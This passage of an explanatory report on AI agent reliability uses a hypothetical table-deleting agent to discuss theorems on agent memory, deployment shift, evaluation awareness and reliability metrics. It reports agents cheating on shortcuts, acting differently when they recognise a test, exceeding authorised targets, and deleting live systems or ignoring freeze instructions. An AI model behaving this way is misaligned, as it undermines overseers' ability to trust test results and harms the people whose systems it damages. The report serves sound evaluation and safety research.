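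If it always bets "live", it is right to do so after the first history and wrong after the second. If it always bets "abandoned", it is the other way round. If it bets at random, its probabilities of making the wrong bet after the two histories still add up to one. On average it makes the wrong bet half the time, and each wrong bet costs at least c(γ). Let q be the share of test draws that produce such a pair of histories, together with a question that separates them, where the agent's memory is the same for both. Then

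average regret ≥ q × c(γ)/2

With γ = 0.4, aliasing on 5% of cases causes regret of at least 0.022, which a careful test would probably detect. Aliasing on 0.1% of cases may cause regret of as little as 0.0004. The agent would then still achieve 99.96% of the best attainable score, and the problem would not show up in a benchmark average even if those cases were the destructive ones.

How bad this is depends on how the agent acts on its bets. If it always bets "abandoned" and then deletes the table, it gets one history wrong in every such pair. In 10,000 bets, it would delete about five tables that were almost certainly live. The safety claim in the opening section allowed less than one such deletion in 10,000 requests, so an agent could have a nearly perfect average and still fall far short of the claim.

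The remedy is to test the destructive cases more often than they arise in use. If they make up half of the pairs and the agent aliases all of them, its regret is at least 0.22. The destructive cases also need their own score. Nayebi derives a limit on aliasing for tests that fall into separate groups, but it loosens quickly as a group gets smaller. If destructive cases make up 1% of the tests and overall regret is 0.001, the limit still allows aliasing on 22.5% of draws within that group.

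What an agent must remember depends on the questions it will face, so the theorem does not force it to store a full belief state. A one-line note that the year-end accounts use the table would separate the two histories, and the agent could forget everything else it saw in January. As Nayebi puts it, no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish internal states that the goals never test.

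### Environments that look the same but need different actions

Sometimes the agent doesn't know what kind of environment it is in. Railway's dashboard and API, for example, had different rules on whether a user could undo a deletion. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that works in several environments and must infer from experience which one it is in. They point out that the agent in the earlier work by Richens and colleagues always knows its task and has a single fixed environment.

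One theorem covers two environments that share a visible state but need different actions there. It assumes that any nearly optimal agent reaches this state with at least some minimum probability, that no action is good in both environments, and that the wrong action reduces performance by at least a certain amount. Under these assumptions, an agent that is close enough to optimal in both environments must have a different memory in each when it reaches the shared state.

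Yamin and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 when each memory is equally likely in both environments and 1 when no memory occurs in both. The distance is at least 1 minus an error term for each environment. Each term is the agent's shortfall from the best attainable value, divided by the product of the minimum probability of reaching the state, the discount factor for rewards that arrive that late, and the value lost by taking the wrong action. If the agent always reaches the state, rewards are not discounted, the wrong action loses 1 point and the agent falls short by 0.05 points in each environment, then the distance is at least 0.9. Somebody who saw only the agent's memory could then identify the environment 95% of the time.

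If nearly optimal agents reach the state in only 5% of runs, the theorem guarantees nothing at the same shortfall. Like the other theorems, it is weaker for rare situations.

The condition that no action is good in both environments also excludes many cautious agents. If referring a table to a person has little downside in either environment, an agent can refer every unclear table without remembering which environment it is in. A safe default can therefore replace some of the memory that a dependable agent would otherwise need, though the agent then does less useful work.

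To illustrate the theorem, Yamin and colleagues built ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent sees its position and knows whether to reach the upper or the lower end, but in half of the cases the up and down controls are swapped. It can discover this only by trying one. The researchers trained six kinds of agent for 5,000 episodes each and repeated the training eight times:

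| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Remembers the last few positions and actions | 88% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 75% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and actions | 78% |
| No memory, told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |
| Recurrent network, told whether the controls are swapped | 78% |

A recurrent network carries an internal summary from one step to the next, so it can in principle remember the whole episode. The agents with memory did far better than the one without, but lack of memory does not explain the whole gap. An agent that guessed at the fork would succeed half the time, so the memoryless agent's 19% success rate means that its training also went wrong. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to contradictory training signals, which left the agent hesitating at the fork. Training problems must also affect the recurrent networks, because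 even the one that was told about the controls reached only 78%.

The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to predict whether the controls were swapped from the agents' internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, the classifier did no better than chance for any of the agents that had not been told, because nothing in the corridor indicates whether the controls are swapped. Once the agents had tried one arm and come back, the classifier was right 97% to 100% of the time for the agents with memory and 50% of the time for the agent without.

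A second theorem shows that if an agent's memory is good enough to estimate the value of certain one-step goals, a decoder can use that memory to predict approximately what each action will do next. In ForkWorld, a decoder using the first recurrent network's memory got the next position at the fork wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position. For the agent without memory, the decoder was no better than guessing.

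These results fit the theory, but they are not a strict test of the bound. The theorem compares each agent with one that already has the right policy for its environment. Such an agent would choose correctly the first time and never return to the fork, whereas the classifier succeeded only on later visits. A wrong turn in ForkWorld also adds only a few steps, whereas an agent that has to delete a live table to learn how deletion works does the damage before it learns.

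### What an assessor can do with these results

The theorems are most useful as a source of tests. An assessor can build pairs of cases that end in the same observation but need different actions, and check whether the agent treats them differently. Threshold bets can show whether it distinguishes a 0.58% risk from a 0.03% risk. These tests need only the agent's choices, so they work even when the developer keeps the agent's internals private. Richens and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods that look for a world model in a network's activity. They also argue that methods using labelled examples can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent or in the tool that found it. ForkWorld largely avoids this problem, because the same classifier found nothing in the agent without memory.

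Behavioural tests can miss knowledge too. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have learned an accurate model but plan so badly with it that its choices do not reveal the model. For an assessor, this is the safer kind of mistake because it underestimates what the agent knows.

The theorems are harder to use as guarantees. They assume that the agent's regret is low, but regret compares the agent with the best attainable result, which the assessor may not know. A high success rate would show that regret is low, because normalised regret can never exceed the raw failure rate. But the most informative bets have nearly even odds. In the time-out example with k = 4, a perfect agent succeeds only 57% of the time, so its record alone would show only that its regret is at most 43%. To show that its regret is zero, the assessor would need to know the probability the test was meant to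 reveal.

The recovery theorems of Richens and colleagues and Cifuentes also make demanding assumptions about the environment. They require fixed probabilities, but a company's databases change as people create tables and alter software. They also require that every state can be reached from every other, and permanent deletion violates this condition because no action brings the table back. Strictly, the theorems cover the table-clearing agent only where somebody can restore what it deletes. Nayebi's results on betting and memory under partial observation do not need the reachability condition, so they fit the example better.

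When an assessor asks a language model which of two outcomes it would bet on, the answer may have little to do with what the model does as an agent connected to a database. In the theorems, the bet is part of the task and determines whether the agent succeeds. A better test for language models would also make the choice part of the work, for example by letting the agent delete, check or refer real test tables and scoring the consequences. Richens and colleagues and Yamin and colleagues ran their experiments in small artificial environments, so their results do not show how well such tests work with language models.

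Even a perfect result would not show that an agent is safe. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's policy, but does not show whether the agent uses it to plan. An agent could know that a table is live and still delete it, just as Replit's agent changed the live database despite having the freeze instruction. The theorems can support a claim that an agent lacks knowledge it needs, because an agent that aliases dangerous cases is bound to get some of them wrong, but they cannot support a claim that an agent with the right knowledge will act on it.

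## Why can an agent behave differently in deployment than in tests?

Suppose an assessor has tested the table-clearing agent on 1,000 tables and measured how often it fails. The company will then use it on other tables, with newer software and perhaps a newer model. These differences are all deployment variation, but they do not all have the same effect, so it helps to sort them by what changes:

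| What changes | In the table-clearing example |
|---|---|
| The mix of requests | The company adds its finance database, where 30% of the tables are live instead of 10% |
| The wording | A new employee writes "clear out the old customer stuff" instead of naming a table |
| Tools and data formats | The status check starts writing dates with the day first, so the agent reads 3 November (03/11) as 11 March |
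| What the agent can observe | New permissions hide the finance team's activity from the check |
| Cause and effect | A new storage system erases deleted tables immediately, whereas the old one kept them for 30 days |
| The agent itself | After a model update, the agent skips its second check when the first looks clear |

Most of these changes correspond to a part of the POMDP. A new mix of requests changes the belief the agent should start from. In the finance database, a table with one "abandoned" reading has a 2.2% chance of being live, but an agent that still assumes the old mix will estimate 0.58%. Hidden activity changes the observation probabilities, and the new storage system changes the transition probabilities. New wording and formats change how the agent interprets its inputs. The next section covers how much this affects test scores. A model update changes the agent's policy even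 if everything else stays the same.

Several of these changes can happen while the agent is working. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how windows change by themselves and permission prompts appear after an agent has made its plan. It also distinguishes the moment a failure becomes visible from the stage that made it possible. A table deleted in March may result from a permission that somebody granted in January, and a better model would not necessarily have prevented the deletion.

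### An unfamiliar setting as a hidden state

Often nobody tells the agent that anything has changed. Suppose the new permissions hide all activity, so that the check returns "abandoned" for every table. Each reading would look normal on its own. When the check works, 86% of its readings are "abandoned", so 20 in a row would occur only about 5% of the time. An agent that kept count would have reason to be suspicious by then, but if it had been acting on single readings, it would already have deleted about two live tables. An agent that starts each request afresh would never notice, because it can't keep count from one request to the next.

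The setting therefore acts like a hidden state, and evidence about it builds up over time. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to collect rewards. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) shows that the setting acts like a hidden state even if the agent can see everything in every training environment.

Training covers a limited number of environments. Many different environments are consistent with what the agent learned there, so it can at most assign a probability to each candidate. When it enters a new environment, it does not know which candidate is the real one. To get the highest expected reward, it has to solve a POMDP in which the hidden state is the identity of the environment. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP, because the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge.

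In one example, an agent sees a picture and guesses its label until it is right, losing points for each wrong guess. In training, the picture determines the label, so the best policy is to name the right label immediately, which takes no memory or randomness. But a new picture might leave the agent 70% sure of one label, with 20% for a second and 10% for a third. If it always names the most likely label, it repeats the same wrong answer forever on 30% of such pictures. If it remembers its wrong guesses and rules them out, it needs 1.4 guesses on average. Without memory, it does best by guessing at random with probabilities of about 52%, 28% and 20%, which takes 2.6 guesses on average.

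In image classification, an agent with only one guess would name the most likely label, however unsure it was. Acting repeatedly is harder because the agent has to use what its earlier actions revealed. Uncertainty can also favour an action that is not the best in any single candidate environment. For example, an agent that is unsure whether a table is live may do best to refer it to a person, which it would never need to do if it knew.

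The argument assumes that the agent assigns reasonable probabilities to the candidate environments and that the real one is among them. It is also little help in estimating how large the problem is for a given agent. A language model has learned from far more varied material than the small agents in such experiments, but that material is unlikely to include a particular company's databases.

### What a test record says about later choices

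An assessor has a different problem, which is to predict what the agent will do in a new setting from its record in the old one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much the record can reveal under fairly generous assumptions:

- The agent acts on an internal model of cause and effect, and it chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
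- The agent is "grounded" in the test environment, meaning that its model correctly predicts what follows each decision there.
- The assessor knows how often each outcome follows each decision in the tests, and can see the utility Y, which lies between 0 and 1. The assessor cannot see the agent's model.
- The change fixes some variables Z at known values z, and the agent knows this.

They call an agent weakly predictable after such a change if there is at least one decision d\* that it certainly won't take, whichever model it has among those that fit the record. If d\* is a dangerous decision, this is a useful safety guarantee. Theorem 1 states that the agent is weakly predictable, when it sees information c before deciding, if and only if some d\* and some alternative d satisfy

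u(d) × a(d) ÷ (a(d) + m(d)) > (u(d\*) × a(d\*) + m(d\*)) ÷ (a(d\*) + m(d\*))

Here a(d) is the share of tests of decision d in which both c and z occurred, u(d) is the average utility in those tests, and m(d) is the share of all tests of d in which Z did not have the value z. The left side is the lowest value that d could have after the change, and the right side is the highest value that d\* could have. If the left side is greater, no agent that meets the assumptions would choose d\*.

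The condition is simpler when the agent sees nothing before deciding and its decision does not affect Z. Let p be the share of tests in which Z already had the value z. The assessor can then rule out d\* only if

p × (average utility of d − average utility of d\*) > 1 − p

with both averages taken over the tests where Z was z. The difference between the averages can't exceed 1. If the new condition held in half of the tests or fewer, the assessor can therefore rule out nothing.

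Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments, here called A and B. In the tests, 40% of patients had blood pressure at one particular level. Treatment A worked for all of these patients and B for half of them. Across all patients, A worked for 60% and B for 40%. The hospital then starts giving every patient a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. Two agents could have the following expectations:

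| | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents, in the tests | 60% | 40% |
| First agent, after the change | 80% | 20% |
| Second agent, after the change | 40% | 80% |

Both agents choose A throughout the tests and predict every result correctly. After the change, the first still chooses A but the second switches to B. They disagree about the other 60% of patients, whom nobody has observed at the new blood pressure. In the first agent's model, A would now work for two-thirds of those patients and B for none. In the second agent's model, B would work for all of them and A for none. More tests of the same kind would not reveal which model an agent has. To rule out B, more than two-thirds of the test patients would need to have already had the new blood pressure.

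The same difficulty arises with the table-clearing agent if the company moves every table to a storage system that only 40% of the test tables used. The difficulty is greater if somebody tells the agent that storage has changed but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that if nothing else is known about a change, no test record, however long, can rule out any decision. Records from several environments narrow the possibilities, but they widen again if the agent's predictions are slightly wrong or if it has learned to pursue something that tends to accompany the intended goal.

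These worst-case results allow for every model that fits the record, including some that training would be very unlikely to produce, so real agents may be more predictable than the theorem implies. An assessor who wants to rely on that needs evidence about the agent's training or internals, because the record of its choices isn't enough to show it. It is simpler to test the agent under the new condition before using it there.

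### Does the agent know that it is being tested?

An assessor can test the agent on the new storage system, but can't fully reproduce the condition of not being tested. In the notation above, z would be "this is real use" and p would be zero. This matters only if the agent can tell tests from real use and acts on the difference, in which case the test results may be misleading however many tests the assessor runs.

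Evaluation awareness is the ability to recognise a test. It can bias results in either direction, since a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it expects no real consequences. Suppose an agent deletes a live table in 0.1% of the requests it classifies as tests and 1% of those it classifies as real. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, its failure rate will be 0.19% in testing and about 0.96% in deployment, roughly five times as high.

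The most direct way to measure whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether an exchange served a practical purpose or measured the model. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. In all three families of closed models, the newest model scored best.

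A model's score for recognising tests can depend partly on how it is measured. Every model that judged the transcripts rated the ones written by Claude as more like real use than those written by other models, so the choice of transcripts can change a ranking. The questions that worked best also differed from model to model. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that fails to recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise it unprompted. They acknowledge that this assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

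Other researchers look in what models write while they work for signs that they know they are being tested, and the results depend heavily on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models mentioned being in a test in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that OpenAI cites found that six models did so in 57.0% to 83.7% of runs of a safety test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of cases of comparable real work.

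A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic reports this for Claude Mythos 5, so its researchers also examine the model's internal activity. For the newer Mythos 5.2, an investigator with access to that activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

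A model's internal activity and its written answers often differ in whether they show signs that it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of all six models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model recognized a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers contained one. The models were much smaller than the leading ones, and the internal measure was simple, but a search of the written reasoning alone could miss most cases of test awareness.

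### What does recognising a test change?

The evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and saw modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. The system card, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, offers two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. In that case, the model would also do this in real use, and the suppression would have removed a useful habit.

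A simple experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 is more worrying. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong author, peralice (2026), gave the model a test with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. But because the experiment changed only the information about being tested, it is better evidence that such information affects behaviour than a count of how often models mention tests.

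Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite pattern. Their test measured whether models respect warnings, and all six models did worse in it than in matched real tasks, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs in which they guessed the purpose correctly, but in 22.8% of runs in which they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook the warning for one. Infobae adds that the matching was approximate. Some scenarios may also have been more confusing than others, which would produce both wrong guesses and failures.

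*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. Anthropic judged the effects of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 to be modest, but considered the trend worth watching.

These findings are compatible if the effect depends on the model and on what the model thinks the test measures. A high rate of test awareness is then a reason to doubt a result, but it does not show whether the result is too good or too bad. cheema's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 card contains almost no estimate of how awareness changed behaviour. An assessor needs to establish that the agent acts the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. Some assessors have already decided that they cannot. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator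 who declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because it so often stated that it was in a test.

More realistic tests help for a while. According to OpenAI, models detect artificial data, inconsistent responses from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. Each generation detects more, so a model may recognize a test that its predecessor did not. Even a replay of a real conversation can be recognizable as a test if the simulated tools contradict each other. A company could avoid simulation by letting the table-clearing agent propose deletions on its real databases while a person carries them out. The agent might still infer from its permissions that somebody is checking its work.

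### When a test reaches real systems

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. In the deletion that Antipov reported, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one during ordinary use. Developers have since found that their own evaluations can lead to similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had acted on real organisations during evaluations whose misconfigured set-up let them reach outside systems. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, that same month.

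An agent's blame for such an accident depends partly on what it could observe. The signs that OpenAI lists indicate that a target is simulated. Real targets lack these signs, but so do good simulations, and developers work hard to remove the signs from their simulations. Suppose that one target in 1,000 is real by accident, and that half of the simulated ones look entirely real. A target that looks real then has a 0.2% chance of being real. The agent would be right to think it is probably in a simulation, but as with a single "abandoned" reading, a 0.2% chance of being wrong may still be too high for an action that does serious damage.

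Making tests more realistic also makes it harder for an agent to notice that it has left the test, since an agent that has met thousands of convincing simulations has good reason to expect another. Instructions that list the systems the agent may access avoid this problem, because the agent can keep to the list without working out which systems are real.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but a model that recognises the test might behave differently elsewhere. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings,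 and that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness.

Recognising the danger may not stop an agent either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity shows it represents these actions as transgressive. Developers therefore also need controls that work whatever the agent believes about its situation. For Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and monitoring of all internal tool use. The monitoring alerts people who can stop a run.

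## How reliable are current agents when they are tested repeatedly?

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, even if the task hasn't changed. Developers can switch off the deliberate randomness in a language model's choice of words, but Rabanser and colleagues note that rounding errors and the load on a provider's servers still make runs differ. Agent benchmarks typically report a single run, which can't reveal these differences.

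### Succeeding once or every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs. pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of k runs of the same task, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all of them. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of runs. A steady agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, while an erratic agent solves every task with a probability of 0.8. Their average scores are identical, but the other measures are not:

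| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency by taking the share of successful runs for each task, p̂, and averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed.

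The right measure depends on what happens to a failed run. A programmer who asks for five versions of a function and keeps one that passes its tests cares about pass@5. When every run takes effect, as in deleting tables, pass^k is more relevant. It is also closer to defining reliability as working without failure over a number of requests, although pass^k repeats one task and real requests differ. The table-clearing agent that follows its status check fails on one request in 200, so its chance of handling 1,000 different requests without deleting a live table is under 1%.

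A consistent agent can still be dangerous. If the check returns the same reading for a table every time, the agent will delete the same live tables in every run of the test. Its outcome consistency will be perfect, as it would be for an agent that fails every task.

### Twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries assess reliability, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it still works when conditions vary, predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety is how much harm its failures do. They turned these into twelve metrics, each from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better:

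| Dimension | Metric | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p̂ − 1)² |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
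| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool interfaces ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure |
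| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation of the rules |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the violations, where they occur |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 GAIA questions, which may require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds under a written policy. A run succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

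Each agent ran every task five times. The researchers also gave it five paraphrases of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations like those real users make, and injected faults into its tool calls with a probability of 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to check the records for rule violations.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives scores averaged over both benchmarks. Alongside the range across all 15 agents, the table below shows the τ-bench scores of two OpenAI models released about four months apart, from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

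| | All 15 agents, both benchmarks | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17–80% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Order of actions | 0.58–0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Resources | 0.68–0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Faults | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment | 0.82–1.00 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Prompt | 0.76–0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
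| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | 0.43–0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Compliance | 0.67–0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Harm | 0.39–0.88 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over two years, accuracy improved greatly but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's open-ended tasks allow more ways to fail.

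### Do agents fail at random?

The agents chose similar actions from run to run but often in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

An agent can score high on outcome consistency by failing regularly. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 17%, scores 0.80, well above GPT-5.5's two-benchmark average of 0.71. Testing with only five runs also overstates consistency, because a few runs often agree by luck. The erratic agent would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36. Multiplying the five-run score by 5, subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 corrects for this. On τ-bench, the correction lowers GPT-5.5's score from 0.83 to 0.79 and GPT-5.2's from 0.80 to 0.74.

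The corrected score C and the accuracy A together give the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed:

pass^2 = A − (1 − C)/4

The chance of succeeding twice rose from about 54% for GPT-5.2 to about 74% for GPT-5.5, almost entirely because accuracy rose. Outcome consistency hardly changed. Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to exclude gains from higher accuracy, but a company that counts failures would still notice them.

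Based on the same figures, when GPT-5.5 fails a τ-bench task, a retry also fails about 74% of the time. For GPT-5.2, the rate is about 84%. These estimates are rough because they are based on 26 tasks, but they suggest that most failures on this benchmark come from tasks the agent regularly gets wrong.

Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that in the company's own test of routine office tasks, a retry usually produced the same wrong answer, and models from rival developers failed on the same tasks in the same way. Toloka concludes that agents misunderstand what a policy requires. This is weak evidence, because Toloka is a vendor testing with its own tasks. If the finding held up, asking another model to check the work would help little, just as a second status check doesn't help if it reads the same out-of-date record as the first.

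The study was corrected after four outside researchers independently noticed that the February preprint's formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed at all. The 30% to 75% range reported in the preprint was therefore, in effect, the share of tasks on which all five runs ended the same way. The Princeton team also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file in their working directory or copies of the benchmark online. It closed these leaks for the final version, so older GAIA scores are not comparable with the new ones.

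### Rewording and tool failures

Most agents scored close to 1 for coping with tool failures, but the test was milder than a fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times, and these retries work with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail only 10.5% of the time, so about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. The changes to the environment were also limited to things like date formats and field names. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge leaving out larger changes, such as a new version of a tool or a reorganised database.

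Rewording the instructions caused more problems. Most of the leading models handled it well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. A slight misreading may not matter for a customer-service agent, which has only a few valid actions to choose from, but an agent searching the web can make an early mistake that its later steps build on.

The metric can miss some of the effect of rewording because it compares only overall accuracy. GPT-5.5's score of 1.00 means it succeeded at least as often with reworded instructions as with the originals, but it may have failed on different tasks. That would still be a problem for a company whose staff word the same request in different ways.

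### Does an agent know when it has failed?

An agent's stated confidence is useful if it helps people choose which results to check. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests and fails on 200, and a person has time to review 200. If the agent is always less confident about its failures than about its successes, the person can catch every failure by reviewing the 200 results with the lowest confidence. If its confidence is unrelated to success, the person will catch about 40.

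Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, which calibration does not capture. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every task and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, no better than chance. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

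Even on τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues report that for most models, handing low-confidence cases to people would work no better than handing over cases picked at random. They name Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as the only exceptions, and say these are modest. GPT-5.5's discrimination of 0.72 seems better than that, but the estimate is uncertain because it comes from 26 tasks.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, but it also depends on accuracy. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on τ-bench, and would have scored 0.837 by reporting its average success rate, 79.5%, as its confidence after every task. Its individual confidence ratings were therefore barely more informative than that average. GPT-5.2 scored 0.695, worse than the 0.761 it would have got by always reporting its own success rate. The Brier score makes up a third of the overall score and rises when an agent succeeds more often,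 although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. Predictability may therefore have improved less than the score did.

### Why safety has its own score

Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from the overall score because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still score well. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement that good results on other measures cannot offset.

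Even the safety score is itself an average. It equals 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 violated a rule in 6.4% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score is 0.96. That average severity implies that between a fifth and nearly half of the violations were high-severity, or roughly 1% to 3% of all cases. The safety score doesn't show this rate, which an airline would want to know.

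The most common violations across all models were financial, such as wrong charges or refunds. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones. GPT-4o made the judgements behind all these counts, which Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation. They also tested only one set-up of tools and instructions per benchmark. Where the model allowed it, they turned off deliberate randomness, so agents may be less consistent when developers leave it on to improve accuracy.

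### Would a more capable agent make these measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy for today's agents, because agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability as much as the steady and erratic agents do. They accept that separate measurement would become unnecessary if models reached perfect accuracy, since an agent that never fails is also consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. But they expect perfect scores to remain out of reach because researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks.

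A company's own work may stay the same while models improve, so harder benchmarks are a weak reason for it to keep measuring. An agent that only has to clear out tables could, in principle, become good enough at it. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes work without supervision requires 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it.

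They acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they settled on the list before running any experiments. They also note that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but would still reach 100% in three years if the trend in the February preprint continued in a straight line. They expect instead that going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Nobody has yet shown which projection is right, and benchmarks of 26 and 165 tasks are too small to distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%.

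### Longer tasks

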